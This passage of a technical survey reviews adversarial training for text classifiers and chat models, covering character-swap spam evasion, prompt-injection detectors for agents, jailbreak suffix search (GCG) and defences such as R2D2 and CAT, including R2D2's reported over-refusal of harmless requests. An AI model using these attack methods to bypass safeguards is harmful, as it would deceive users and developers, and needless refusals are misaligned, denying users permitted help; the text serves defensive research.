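| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar symbols, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
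| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over almost fully within a family of similar edits but not to letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The model trained on two attacks was at most 2.3 points behind the fully trained one on the visible edits, but 19.8 points behind on foreign letters.

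The gap in points exaggerates the contrast, because the visible edits rarely fooled BERT even before adversarial training. Training on two attacks gave half the gain of full training for spaces inside words (2.3 of 4.6 points) and two-thirds for foreign letters (38.4 of 58.2 points). By this measure, protection carried over to foreign letters at least as well as to spaces. The practical problem is still serious, since one message in five got past the filter, and Salman and colleagues confirmed that foreign letters survive delivery to real phones. Reversed text does not, so its row matters less for spam filtering.

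The scores may also be too high overall, because Salman and colleagues tested the retrained models on messages they had altered earlier instead of running new attacks on those models. The A2T experiments showed that old adversarial examples can make a retrained model look far more robust than it is.

#### Inserted text

Attackers can also leave the existing words alone and add new ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested this on rerankers. An insertion succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised the score of a relevant passage. The other two columns give the average number of edits an attack needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top, with failures counted as 512:

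| Training | Simple edits | Swaps proposed by a language model | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip edits | 202 | 111 | 21.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 168 | 90.9 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 82.5 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 87.5 | 21.1% |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on edits gave no protection against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. For reward models, however, training on inserted text raised the number of simple edits needed for a successful attack from 98 to 163, more than PGD did.

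The combined training in the last row included examples of both simple edits and inserted text, so only the swaps proposed by a language model were new to it. On these swaps, it did no better than training on simple edits alone (116 edits against 115), although it had a small lead for retrievers and reward models. Its broad protection therefore came mostly from including more kinds of attack in training.

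### Paraphrases by language models

A paraphrase can change every word in a sentence and their order, so it is much further from the original text than a version with a few synonyms swapped. In the reranker tests, training on paraphrases written by a language model gave almost no protection against other attacks.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, obtained a more encouraging result when the paraphrases came from the attacker. Their classifier protects AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as making payments. It checks each sentence of an incoming web page or email and removes those that look like instructions planted by an attacker. To harden the classifier, they trained it on planted instructions that a language model had paraphrased without feedback from the classifier. They also used a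 single gradient step to perturb the vectors that represent a whole sentence and its context.

The test attack was much stronger than either. It rewrote the planted instructions repeatedly, using the defended agent's reactions as a guide. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, the attacker's success rates were:

| Defence | Fixed instructions | Adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% |
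| PIGuard, an existing detector | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| The new classifier, without adversarial training | 0.0% | 8.0% |

Both kinds of adversarial training further reduced the success rate of adaptive rewriting, to as low as 0% with a modest drop in the number of tasks the agent completed. The two kinds did almost equally well, though training on paraphrases usually led to a slightly smaller drop in completed tasks. Training on perturbed vectors can therefore protect against rewrites that the classifier never saw, even though the vectors need not match any real sentence.

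This is the strongest evidence here for protection against a new kind of attack, but the supporting curves show only the best trade-offs among several training strengths, and those were picked using results from the same adaptive attack. A developer who had to choose the strength in advance could get a worse trade-off.

### Other languages

All the tests so far used mainly or only English. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, studied sentiment classifiers for Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers but few synonym databases. They trained five models on four datasets, adding paraphrases, back-translations through English, or examples from all their attack families. The table gives average attack success rates after training:

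| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Ahmed and colleagues infer that training on one attack also helps against others. Their main experiment can't support this because it includes no undefended models for comparison, so 33.5% under TextFooler may or may not be an improvement. In a separate test, paraphrases fooled one undefended BanglaBERT model about 13% of the time, compared with an average of 16.3% for the BanglaBERT models after adversarial training. This gives some reason to doubt the inference, but the texts and set-up differed, so it doesn't show that training did harm.

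The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of training examples. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, while the three training regimes differed by at most 4.5 points. Ahmed and colleagues used one random seed and no human judges. The lack of judges is a particular problem for BAE, which often changed the meaning of English reviews.

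### Another dataset

A defence's ranking can change from one dataset to another. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAFER added 12.1 points under BERT-Attack on AG News and 32.7 on IMDB. InfoBERT, another method that perturbs embeddings, added 15.2 points on AG News and 5.5 on IMDB.

Li and colleagues retrained every defence on each dataset, so their results show whether a method works on other texts, but not whether a trained model stays robust when the texts change. High accuracy on new clean text doesn't show that either. Before any adversarial training, Salman and colleagues' BERT model caught 910 of 913 messages from a newer collection of phishing texts but missed most spam containing foreign letters.

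Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik modelled their training data on three groups of AgentDojo tasks: banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In the banking and Slack tests, adversarial training made adaptive attacks much less successful, with little or no drop in the number of tasks the agent completed. In tests with the code-sharing site GitHub, which was not among the three groups, attacks became only modestly less successful and the agent completed far fewer tasks. This is only weak evidence that the protection was tied to the training data, because the GitHub tasks may have been harder to defend.

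### How to test for unseen attacks

Tests of robustness to unseen attacks should hold out whole families of attack. Training on TextFooler and testing on PWWS holds out an attack but not a family, since both replace words with synonyms. A stricter test removes every word-substitution attack from training, then does the same for misspellings, inserted text and paraphrases in turn. Evaluators should explain how they group attacks, because the grouping affects the result. Salman and colleagues grouped word replacements with misspellings but separated foreign letters from invisible characters, although the latter two both exploit the way computers encode text. Each test should generate new attacks against the finished model, and against an undefended model under the same conditions.

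Evaluations should report the worst result beside the mean, because the mean can mislead. In Raina and colleagues' misspelling experiment, training on DeepWordBug examples raised mean accuracy across all four attacks by 7.7 points, from 22.4% to 30.2%. Excluding DeepWordBug itself, the mean gain was 4.5 points. The lowest score after training was 22.4%, under TextFooler. If an attacker could try several methods on the same text, accuracy would usually be lower than that and could not be higher, because a text would count as safe only if it survived all of them.

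An attack can influence a defence without supplying training examples, so it helps to report which attacks were used for tuning. Li and colleagues chose the number of search steps for FreeLB++ by comparing results under the same three attacks they used in their final benchmark. All three count as unseen under Raina and colleagues' definition, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well FreeLB++ would do against an attack that wasn't used to choose its settings. Raina and colleagues found that the best training temperature was similar for all four of their attacks, so a developer may be able to tune on one and keep the others for the final test.

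## Checking a claim of state-of-the-art robustness

Most papers that introduce a defence include a table in which it beats its rivals. A reader can test such a ranking with six checks, beginning with those that need only the table and the description of the experiments:

1. Every row should use the same base model, trained to the same extent.
2. Every defence should face the same attack with the same limits. Rows copied from earlier papers often break this rule.
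3. The developers should tune the rival methods as carefully as their own. Loosening the norm bound alone doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler in tests by Li and colleagues, so a rival at its default settings may be far below its best.
4. The results should come from several training runs, with the spread between them.
5. The test should include enough texts for the gap to exceed sampling error.
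6. The gain should hold on several datasets.

A defence that passes all six still needs a calibration test and a test against held-out attacks.

### How large a gap must be

If a defence keeps a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts correct under attack, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 texts and 31.6% accuracy under attack, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.316 \times 0.684 / 1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points. When two defences are tested on independent samples, both scores have this error, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.1 points. Two equally robust defences will differ by more than two standard errors, roughly 4 points, in about one comparison out of 20.

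On AG News under TextFooler, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 31.6% for FreeLB, 31.0% for TAVAT and 31.8% for InfoBERT. The largest gap, 0.8 points, is too small to favor any of the three. The other two attacks do not settle the order either, since InfoBERT came first under TextBugger with 36.3% but last under BERT-Attack with 42.4%, and the three methods were within 4 points of each other both times. On IMDB under TextFooler, however, InfoBERT's accuracy was only 19.2%, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB and 28.2% for TAVAT, and the choice of texts cannot explain gaps that large.

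The more defences a table compares, the larger the gap that chance alone tends to produce between the best and the worst. If eleven equally robust defences were each tested on their own sample of 1,000 texts, the best would beat the worst by nearly 5 points on average. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many texts, and detecting a one-point gap at this level of accuracy would take about 16,600 texts per defence.

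Comparing two defences text by text on the same sample detects smaller differences than testing them on separate samples. Some texts are easier to attack than others, so with separate samples one defence may look weaker only because its sample contains more of the easy ones.

McNemar's test compares two defences on the same texts, using only the texts where their results differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, both defences withstand the attack on 250, only A does on 66 and only B does on 96. A's total is then 316 and B's is 346, a gap of 3 points that would be inconclusive if the defences had been tested on independent samples. Here, their results differ on 162 texts. If they were equally robust, each should be the only one to withstand the attack on about 81 of these, give or take 13. B's 96 is outside that range, so B is probably more robust.

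Li and colleagues' tables give only totals, so a reader can't run the test on their three defences. The test would be unlikely to show a difference between them under TextFooler anyway, because a gap of 0.8 points is eight texts out of 1,000. That gap would be convincing only if the two models' results differed on no more than about a dozen texts.

Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs. The benchmark by Wang and Lin and the later paper *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* both trained BERT on SST-2 and attacked all 1,821 test sentences with TextFooler at its default settings. Under attack, the model trained with PGD kept 8.7% accuracy in the first paper and 12.6% in the second, while the one trained with Flooding-X kept 11.6% and 4.1%. Because the test sentences were the same, the differences must come from training or from details of the set-up. For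 MRPC, the two papers' figures for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are identical to the second decimal. They probably come from the same runs, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

### Growth bound matrices

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, from July 2025, introduces a defence that limits how strongly a network can react to any change in its input. A growth bound matrix $M$ has one row for each output of a network layer and one column for each input number. The entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on how fast output $i$ can change as input $j$ changes. If a word swap shifts the inputs by $\delta$, then output $i$ changes by at most

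$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

For example, suppose an output can change by at most 0.5 per unit of change in the first coordinate of a word's embedding, and by at most 0.2 per unit in the second. A word swap that moves the embedding by 0.4 and −0.3 can then change the output by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26.

Training reduces these limits by adding them to the loss:

$$(1-\beta)\,L + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

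$L$ is the usual classification loss, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a convolutional network (CNN), each entry of $M$ is the size of the largest filter weight that can connect the input to the output, so the method resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights. An LSTM needs a longer calculation because its sensitivity depends on its current state. The method uses no synonym set and no adversarial examples. On IMDB, an epoch took 25 seconds for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, compared with almost five minutes for the certified training method of Jia and colleagues.

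The headline result is for BERT on IMDB, where the new method's accuracy fell from 92.1% on clean text to 90.6% under the TextFooler attack. Under the same attack, accuracy was 84.4% for Text-CRS, a defence that uses randomised smoothing, and 45.3% for FreeLB++. If accuracy under attack is calculated over all 500 reviews in the test, TextFooler succeeded on only about eight of them.

The comparison fails the first check. The new method freezes BERT, uses its output as word embeddings and trains only a small classifier on top. For the rival defences in the table, Li and colleagues trained BERT itself. The table has no row for the same small classifier on frozen BERT without the growth bound matrix penalty, so a reader can't tell how much of the 90.6% comes from the penalty.

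It also fails the second. Most of the rival scores match those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words in a review. The new method was tested with TextFooler's default settings, which have no such cap. This difference probably lowers the new method's score, so it does not explain the lead, but it makes the size of the lead meaningless. SAFER's score also seems to be wrong or to come from elsewhere, since it is 9.5% in this table and 39.5% in the benchmark.

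The developers tuned $\beta$ for their own models but reused old results for most competing models, so tuning was unequal. The fourth check is impossible because they report no repeated runs.

With only 500 texts per defence, a gap between scores of this size has to exceed about 4 points to be distinguished from sampling error. The lead over Text-CRS is 6.2 points, so it is large enough. But the BERT result covers only one dataset, so it fails the last check.

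The experiments on smaller networks are better designed. They compare the method with four defences on a CNN and a BiLSTM, using IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. Each test used 1,000 texts and three attacks: PWWS, a genetic attack and the particle-swarm attack SememePSO. The new method beat the best rival in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 8.8 points. Six of those leads are too small to rule out chance on independent samples, although winning all 12 suggests some real advantage. It is unclear whether the defences were tuned equally, because the paper gives detailed training settings only for the new method.

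With the penalty, S4, a network that carries a running summary through the text, had 52.6% accuracy under TextFooler, while the BERT version was nearly immune. Because the gap is so large, the BERT version needs a calibration test before anyone relies on it.

The paper also describes 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy". Its results table gives the same figure as accuracy under SememePSO, which shows only that one attack failed on those texts and doesn't certify any of them. The growth bound matrix could contribute to a certificate, but it only limits how much the features entering the final classification step can change, which doesn't by itself guarantee that the label stays the same. For the BiLSTM, it covers only the last step in each reading direction.

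### Removing a principal component

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, also from July 2025, describes PuRe, which changes the vectors that a model produces for a text just before classifying it. BERT's last layer gives one vector per token. In many texts these vectors share a strong common direction, and frequent words such as "the" lie especially close to it. PuRe finds the dominant direction $v_1$ for each text and subtracts every token's component along it:

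$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top$$

Each row of $X$ is one token's vector. Suppose the tokens "the", "superb" and "film" have the vectors (8, −1), (4, 2) and (6, 0). Their dominant direction is horizontal, so PuRe removes the large horizontal component they share, leaving (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A self-attention step without trainable parameters then mixes the token vectors, and their average goes to the classifier.

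The developers hypothesize that attacks exploit the dominant direction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots. The model trains normally with this module. On MRPC, training took 1.2 times as long as usual, compared with 3.3 times for PGD.

The table compares PuRe with the best adversarial training method on each dataset, using BERT under default TextFooler. Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective, CR contains customer reviews and SICK asks whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives the approximate lead needed to rule out chance on independent samples:

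| Dataset | Test texts | No defence | Best adversarial training | PuRe | Lead (points) | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 6.3% | 12.6% (PGD) | 30.4% | 17.7 | 2.6 |
| Subj | 2,000 | 25.3% | 50.3% (TAVAT) | 67.9% | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| CR | 376 | 4.0% | 15.2% (TAVAT) | 37.2% | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| Movie Review | 1,066 | 5.4% | 11.8% (TAVAT) | 25.9% | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 2.3% | 22.0% (DNE) | 17.2% | −4.8 | 2.6 |
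| SICK | 4,906 | 20.8% | 37.2% (PGD) | 38.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

PuRe passes the checks on base model, attack settings and number of texts. It has clear leads on four of the six datasets, but SST-2 and Movie Review should count as little more than one dataset because SST-2 takes its sentences from the Movie Review collection. On MRPC, DNE was more robust than PuRe under TextFooler but much less accurate on clean text (73.0% against 82.2%). PuRe lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training.

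The gain depends on the model. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 37.8% for the large version of DeBERTa, but only from 5.7% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5, a small generative model trained as a classifier. Qwen2.5's accuracy did not improve under the other two attacks.

PuRe's claim fails most clearly on equal tuning. The developers ran the rival methods at their default settings but developed PuRe by comparing versions on the SST-2 test set. They also report attack results on SST-2 for five values of a scaling factor in the self-attention step. The chosen value gave the 30.4% in the main table, while the other four gave between 17.5% and 23.3%. With a worse choice, PuRe would have been about level with adversarial label smoothing, which kept 18.1% without this kind of search. PuRe's large leads on Subj and CR suggest that its advantage is not just a product of tuning on SST-2, but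 its lead on SST-2 is probably inflated.

The comparison also favours PuRe by leaving out FreeLB++ and TTSO. PuRe trains for four epochs, whereas the results for FAT suggest that adversarial training needs many more to reach its full robustness. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so readers can't check whether the differences between methods exceed that variation.

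Other experiments in the paper cast doubt on the explanation. Accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 10.3% when the dominant direction was removed without the self-attention step, which is lower than with PGD. It was 16.1% with self-attention alone, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

Randomness also affects the results. PuRe finds the dominant direction with a fast, randomised approximation. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, which is close to no defence. The developers suspect that unpredictable outputs make attacks harder to build. If so, part of the protection comes from disrupting the attack. An attacker could average several answers to the same query, or attack a copy that uses the exact calculation and try the resulting texts on the original. The developers acknowledge that an attacker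 who knows about PuRe might get around it, but did not test such an attack.

### Claims from 2026

*S-GBT*, a June 2026 successor to the growth bound matrix from the same team, reports the best results on both IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. The new method also limits how quickly the network's sensitivity can change, which matters when several word swaps reinforce each other. For a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, it reports 90.7% accuracy under the SememePSO attack, 23.4 points above the original method.

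The successor's 90.7% covers only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so accuracy under attack over all texts is about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57.4%. The claim to the best result depends on which texts the original method's 67.3% covers, and its paper does not state this. If that figure covers all texts, the successor is about 10 points worse, and the same conversion puts it behind in all 12 comparisons between the two methods. If it covers only correctly labelled texts, the original method's accuracy over all texts is about 49%, and the successor is ahead.

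There seems to be no common leaderboard for comparing this claim with others from 2026, such as Dang and Ma's. A shared list of test texts, with each defence's result on every text, would let readers compare new methods with old ones without retraining the old ones.

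## Training generative models with token search or embedding perturbations

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model gives any label other than the correct one. A generative model can answer a request in many ways, so the attacker aims for a more specific result. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a harmful answer. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has planted an instruction in a web page or document and tries to get the model to obey it. The developer wants the model to refuse a jailbreak, but to ignore an injected instruction and finish the user's task.

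A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken but isn't useful, so training has to preserve usefulness while teaching the model to resist jailbreaks. Evaluations of generative models therefore report usefulness, just as classifier tests report clean accuracy.

Attack success is also harder to measure, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a common test with 510 harmful behaviours and a classifier that judges the answers, and used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Under older measures, which searched answers for certain phrases, the length of the answer alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

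### Token-level and prompt-level attacks

A token-level attack typically leaves the harmful request $x$ unchanged and appends a suffix $s$, a string of tokens chosen to make a particular harmful answer $y^-$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_{s}\; -\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x\oplus s)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\oplus$ joins two texts. In a prompt-level attack, a person or another language model rewrites the whole request to achieve the same goal. PAIR, for example, uses an attacker model that repeatedly revises a request based on the target's answers.

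Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the usual method for finding an adversarial suffix. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each suffix token, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the single swap that most helps the attack. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), one attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, far too many to repeat from scratch at every training step.

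### R2D2: a pool of adversarial prompts

Mazeika and colleagues reduced this computation in R2D2, the adversarial training method they introduced with HarmBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) expands the name as "Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense". R2D2 keeps a pool of adversarial prompts throughout training and uses GCG to refresh them as the model changes. GCG does not run at every step, so the model trains on some prompts more than once before GCG updates them. TAVAT and FAT similarly save time by reusing old embedding perturbations.

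The model trains on these prompts and on ordinary conversations. Fu and Wang write the objective as:

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+\mid \hat x)+\log\big(1-p_\theta(y^-\mid \hat x)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$D_h$ is a set of harmful requests, each with a safe answer $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$, and $\hat x$ is the adversarial version of a request. $D_u$ is a set of ordinary requests with good answers. The first term, the toward loss, makes the safe answer more likely, and the second, the away loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term keeps the model useful. Mazeika and colleagues found that without it, the model could end up refusing everything.

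Even with this term, R2D2 made a model refuse too often. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story", and the R2D2 model often refused them. Earlier tests missed the problem because they used the model's chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, when measuring safety but not usefulness. The model had apparently learned to refuse based partly on the wording and format of the training requests.

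### CAT: perturbing the embeddings of a request

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with projected gradient descent on embeddings, as in the classifier methods. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), a small vector $\delta_i$ shifts the embedding of each token in the harmful request. Each vector has its own norm bound $\epsilon$, whereas FreeLB sets one limit for the whole text. The search takes ten steps of the form

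$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

where $E(x)$ is the sequence of token embeddings and $\eta$ is the step size, and keeps the result within the bound. FreeLB's search raises the loss of the correct label, but CAT's search raises the probability of one chosen harmful answer.

The model then trains on the perturbed request and on ordinary conversations:

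$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between safety and usefulness. Suppose a model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 10% and the harmful answer 40%. The unweighted safety loss is $-\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or 1.39. If training changes the probabilities to 80% and 1%, the loss falls to −4.38.

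This loss has no lower limit, because the harmful answer can always become less likely. R2D2's away loss levels off instead. At a harmful-answer probability of 1%, a small relative change in that probability affects R2D2's away loss only about a hundredth as much as CAT's. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version in CAT but could not find settings that made a model both robust and useful. They kept their own version and added cutoffs that almost stop further training on a loss once it is low enough. (The inequality in their printed formula flattens high losses instead of low ones, which is probably a misprint.)

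In their experiments, the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that." They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and set $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding. To save memory, they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues report up to 100% robustness against real-text attacks while preserving usefulness, but they tested only 40 harmful requests. An attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate of around 7%.

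Fu and Wang later tested CAT on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts each. The table shows how often GCG succeeded. Usefulness is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the answer to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022:

| Model | GCG success, original | GCG success, CAT | Usefulness, original | Usefulness, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
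| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected these models against attacks that use real tokens, reducing GCG's average success rate from 54% to 14%. But average usefulness also fell, from 83% to 47%, and four of the six models ended up below Davinci003. Fu and Wang used the same norm bound and value of $\alpha$ for all six models, so tuning each model separately might have preserved more usefulness.

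### CAPO: a target in place of a usefulness term

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried to preserve usefulness without ordinary conversations. Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while keeping it close to a reference model, usually the model before training. CAPO uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant less prone to overfitting:

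$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_h}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

$p_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets how far training may move away from it. The squared loss has a specific target for the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's. If this ratio is 20 in the original model without an attack, then with $\beta=0.25$ the target under attack is $20\times e^2$, or about 148. Exceeding the target increases the loss, which discourages the extreme changes that could make the model refuse everything.

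Xhonneux and colleagues give the original model the clean request and the model in training the perturbed one, because DPO training became unstable when both received the perturbation. They suspect that the original model's probabilities on clean requests are already close to the desired ones.

### Computing costs

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes that each method needed. R2D2 needed about 128 times as many per adversarial example as CAT or CAPO, and 299 times as many for the whole training run. Fu and Wang's CAT runs took 6 to 17 minutes per model.

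He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, found a much smaller difference. They turned three generative models into classifiers, so their results concern wrong labels instead of harmful answers. They also used a later version of R2D2, which adds to its pool in rounds. For the main test, they attacked 100 IMDB reviews by appending ten tokens, either found with GCG or chosen at random. Compute is in trillions of operations per 512-token training example:

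| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Random-token success | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 98% | 97% | 93% | – |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 8% | 3,750 |
| | CAT | 98% | 8% | 1% | 185 |
| | Latent | 95% | 2% | 0% | 167 |
| | Low-rank with surrogate | 98% | 15% | 5% | 140 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 100% | 99% | 98% | – |
| | R2D2 | 96% | 35% | 7% | 331 |
| | CAT | 97% | 35% | 3% | 76 |
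| | Latent | 95% | 10% | 6% | 66 |
| | Low-rank with surrogate | 98% | 26% | 38% | 39 |
| Pythia 1.4B | None | 97% | 97% | 73% | – |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 19% | 5% | 162 |
| | CAT | 98% | 19% | 4% | 32 |
| | Latent | 96% | 14% | 1% | 29 |
| | Low-rank with surrogate | 94% | 33% | 14% | 20 |

R2D2 used 4 to 20 times as much compute as CAT. The ratio varies so much between the two papers because it depends on how long each token search runs and how many training examples it is spread over. The Llama figure partly reflects the settings, because He and colleagues halved that model's batch size, which spread the search over half as many examples.

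R2D2 was never more robust than CAT against GCG attacks, even though R2D2 was trained on suffixes generated by GCG. He et al. note that more rounds of training might have improved R2D2.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the token embeddings. It resisted GCG attacks best on all three models in this test and used slightly less compute than CAT. But the latent training runs updated all of a model's parameters, while CAT updated less than 1% of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the perturbation is applied.

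He and colleagues' own method makes latent training cheaper in two ways:

- **A low-rank defence.** The original parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction to the vectors of the last tokens at one early or middle layer. The correction contains at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.
- **A smaller model for the attack.** The search runs on a copy without the 25% of neurons that matter least to the loss, as measured by each neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient. The full model then trains on the perturbation found this way.

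Together, these changes reduced compute by an average of 29.6% compared with ordinary latent training. Robustness was worse on all three models in the table, so the method mainly suits developers who don't have enough compute for full training. In separate measurements on the two smaller models, it cut peak memory use by 57% and 74%.

On Pythia, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the search for training perturbations used the full network, 33% when it used a copy with a quarter of the neurons removed, and 89% when it used a copy with half removed. Removing a random quarter instead raised GCG's success to 95%. The perturbations evidently have to match the full model's weaknesses quite closely to be useful in training.

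Token search still had an advantage on very short texts. PasswordMatch inputs are 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix makes up a large part of the text. On this task, GCG succeeded against Pythia 4% of the time after R2D2, compared with 88% after latent training and 52% after the low-rank method. He and colleagues report no CAT result for this task. A likely reason for the gap is that small shifts to existing vectors poorly approximate the effect of adding ten new tokens.

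### Why perturbed embeddings might protect against real tokens

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation for CAT's success. They study a much simpler model that learns from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear rule, such as a price that depends on size and age, followed by a question. The model multiplies each example by an embedding matrix $W$ and then applies one layer of simplified attention.

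During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, an attacker shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before the embedding step, as a rough equivalent of an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

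The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$. $\mathcal{O}$ leaves out constant factors. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the upper bound on the error, so perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the inputs themselves.

The proof assumes normally distributed data, particular starting parameters, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also replaces the real training loss with a simpler upper bound. These simplifications make the problem solvable but leave out much of the difficulty of language. The inputs are continuous vectors that an attacker can shift slightly, so the theory doesn't cover attacks that replace one token with another.

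The result is also only an upper bound on the error. The constant at the end of the bound remains however large $\epsilon$ becomes, and $\epsilon$ has little effect on the bound while $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\sigma_{\min}$. If $W$ stays fixed, the formula for the trained model implies that its predictions shrink towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that ignores its examples is hard to manipulate but useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The theory therefore makes it plausible that CAT protects against attacks that use real tokens, but it does not show that a larger perturbation gives a better model.

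#### A penalty on the embedding matrix

The formula suggests that robust models should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here, $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the $\beta$ in CAPO). The method, ER-CAT (embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training), added roughly 90 to 200 seconds to each training run.

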